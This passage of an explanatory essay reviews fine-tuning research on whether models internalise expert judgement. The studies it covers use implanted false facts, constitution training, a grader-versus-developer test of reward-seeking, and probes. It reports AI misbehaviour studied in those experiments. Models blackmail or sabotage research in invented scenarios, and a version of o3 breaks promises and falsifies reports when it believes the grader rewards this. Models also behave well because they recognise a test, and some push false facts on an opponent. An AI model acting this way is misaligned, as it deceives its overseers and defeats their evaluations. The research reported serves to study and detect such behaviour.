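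The researchers then tested whether each model would keep the fact under pressure. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in texts that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact. The model that had only been given an instruction often gave the fact up. The model trained on documents usually kept it, unless the fact was absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

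An expert's correction may be similarly shallow if it contradicts something the model has read thousands of times. But a model should not always hold firm. Some of the trained models tried to convince their opponent of the false fact, and a model that defended the nurse's rule against a cardiologist's good reasons would be dangerous. The study covered isolated facts, which are easier to state and test than a nurse's judgement.

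The researchers had to stop the trained models from mentioning the fact in answers to unrelated questions. They did so by mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and putting a marker before each invented document.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether models apply the values they can recite. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Models that recalled the constitution better also resorted to blackmail less often in invented scenarios, so they had not merely memorised it. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

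The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but that training rewarded the same harmless behaviour. To show that an expert's rule lasts, developers would have to retrain the model on something that does not reward following the rule.

### The expert's judgement or the grader's taste?

The gaming of rubrics suggests that a model trained on scores may learn to produce whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the expert wants, such a model gives the same answers as one that has learned the expert's judgement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader.

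The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a behaviour f and the developers preferred its opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If R is how often a copy shows f, then

gap = R(grader wants f, developers do not) − R(developers want f, grader does not).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the other party's. The documents had to describe the two parties as wanting conflicting things, because in early trials models that learned what one party wanted behaved as if the others wanted it too.

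The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the job finished and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the preferences were reversed | Gap |
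|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A task about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader rewarded. Testing it only where the grader and developers agreed would not have revealed this.

To check the method, the researchers trained other models to each please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. A small gap may also mean only that the documents had little effect, since models often stated the new preferences when asked but did not recall them while working.

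A hospital could use the same approach. One copy of its model would learn that the automatic grader rewards a tracing for every patient, while nurses want tracings only for patients who need them. The other copy would learn the reverse. A model that had internalised the nurse's judgement should make the same decisions about the same patients in both cases.

### Do reasons teach more than verdicts?

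If an expert's reasons help a model learn her judgement, a model trained on those reasons should perform better than one trained only on her verdicts. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results.

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from health records who would develop dementia within five years. Models trained to give only a prediction reached an average AUROC of 73.4%, compared with 60.4% for models trained to write an explanation first. A clinical expert had rated a sample of the training explanations as accurate, so poor explanations are unlikely to have caused the gap.

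The order turned out to matter. In a further comparison, the researchers put the verdict first and left the explanations unchanged.

| Model | Verdict only | Explanation, then verdict | Verdict, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 73.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 67.6% | 78.8% |

A language model that knew the right answers wrote the training explanations. In use, the trained model has to write its explanation without knowing the answer, so a plausible but mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. Experts' explanations could cause the same problem if, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, people often work out their reasons after the fact.

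*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) also reports that training on explanations lowered scores on three of four collections of harmful content, in the worst case from 74.2 to 38.3. In reinforcement learning, rewarding sound reasoning as well as correct verdicts raised the score on all four. Training a model to copy explanations may therefore lower its performance even where rewarding good explanations improves it.

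In *CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026), human experts wrote the corrections. The task was to decide from titles and abstracts which articles belonged in a review of methods for establishing causes of death. A large model gave its reasoning and verdict on 3,833 articles, and an expert corrected its reasoning on the 1,346 where its verdict differed from the experts'. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the results and tested it on 1,000 other articles, 166 of which belonged in the review.

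| What the smaller model learned from | Relevant articles found, out of 166 | Articles wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts alone | 151 | 106 |
| The large model's reasoning | 160 | 325 |
| The same reasoning with experts' corrections | 160 | 119 |

With the corrections, the model found nine more relevant articles than with verdicts alone, but it also wrongly included 13 more. Agarwal and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The fall from 325 wrong inclusions to 119 is larger, but the model in the middle row had no human supervision and presumably learned the large model's wrong verdicts too, so correcting those verdicts might have been enough to produce the fall. The researchers did not try placebo corrections, which could have settled this. Claude Sonnet 5, with no training on the task, found 153 relevant articles and wrongly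 included 117.

Including reasons in training examples has helped most clearly with values. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach its goal, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced this to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers produced these examples by giving a model extra instructions, so the examples may have differed in other ways too.

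Conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas were quite unlike the test, but they worked as well with far less text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained partly on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

These results may be compatible. The ethical reasons were principles that settled the case, while a dementia diagnosis depends on many weak signals that a short explanation cannot cover. If so, the nurse's remark about metformin is worth training on, but training on an explanation she invents for a vague unease may be worse than training on her verdict alone.

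Developers may want to include reasons in the training data even where they do not improve the verdicts. *TLRD* (2026) reports that models trained only on verdicts almost completely lost the ability to explain them, and often did worse when asked to explain. Losing this ability makes the models' mistakes harder to find. But it does not prove that the models only imitate, since an experienced nurse may also be unable to explain her best judgements.

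### Is behaviour enough?

One view is that only behaviour matters, because patients benefit from correct decisions however the model reaches them, and outsiders can test behaviour without access to the weights. On this view, a model that passes enough varied tests has learned the rule in every sense that matters to a hospital.

The opposing view is that no set of tests covers every case, and that two models can behave the same way on every test for different reasons. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between grader and users as a test and writing the code that users preferred. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader, even when it wrote nothing about one.

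Evidence from a model's internals can therefore reveal possibilities that its behaviour hides, but a probe does not settle whether they are true. If a note mentions only metformin and a probe detects diabetes in the triage model's activations, but the model still orders no tracing, the model is probably failing to use that information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can locate changes to their activations, and found that a probe can succeed even when the model's own report is wrong.

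As with hair colour, however, a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a truth-detecting probe relied on with those that most affected a model's true-or-false answers. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both lists.

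The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features on both lists changed 13–27% of answers, removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, a smaller gap. The result still supports Barez's plan to switch off suspected parts as well as read them.

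Slocum and colleagues found that probes also did not reliably separate lasting knowledge from a reminder. An ordinary truth probe classed most of the implanted facts as true, including those the model had only from an instruction and often gave up under pressure. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because invented documents may leave traces in the activations that have nothing to do with disbelief.

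Behavioural tests are therefore stronger evidence than probes about whether a model has internalised an expert's rule, and probes are most useful for suggesting which tests to run. Højmark and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. If a probe found that the triage model encoded which hospital a note came from, developers could put the same patients into another hospital's template and see whether the tracings changed.
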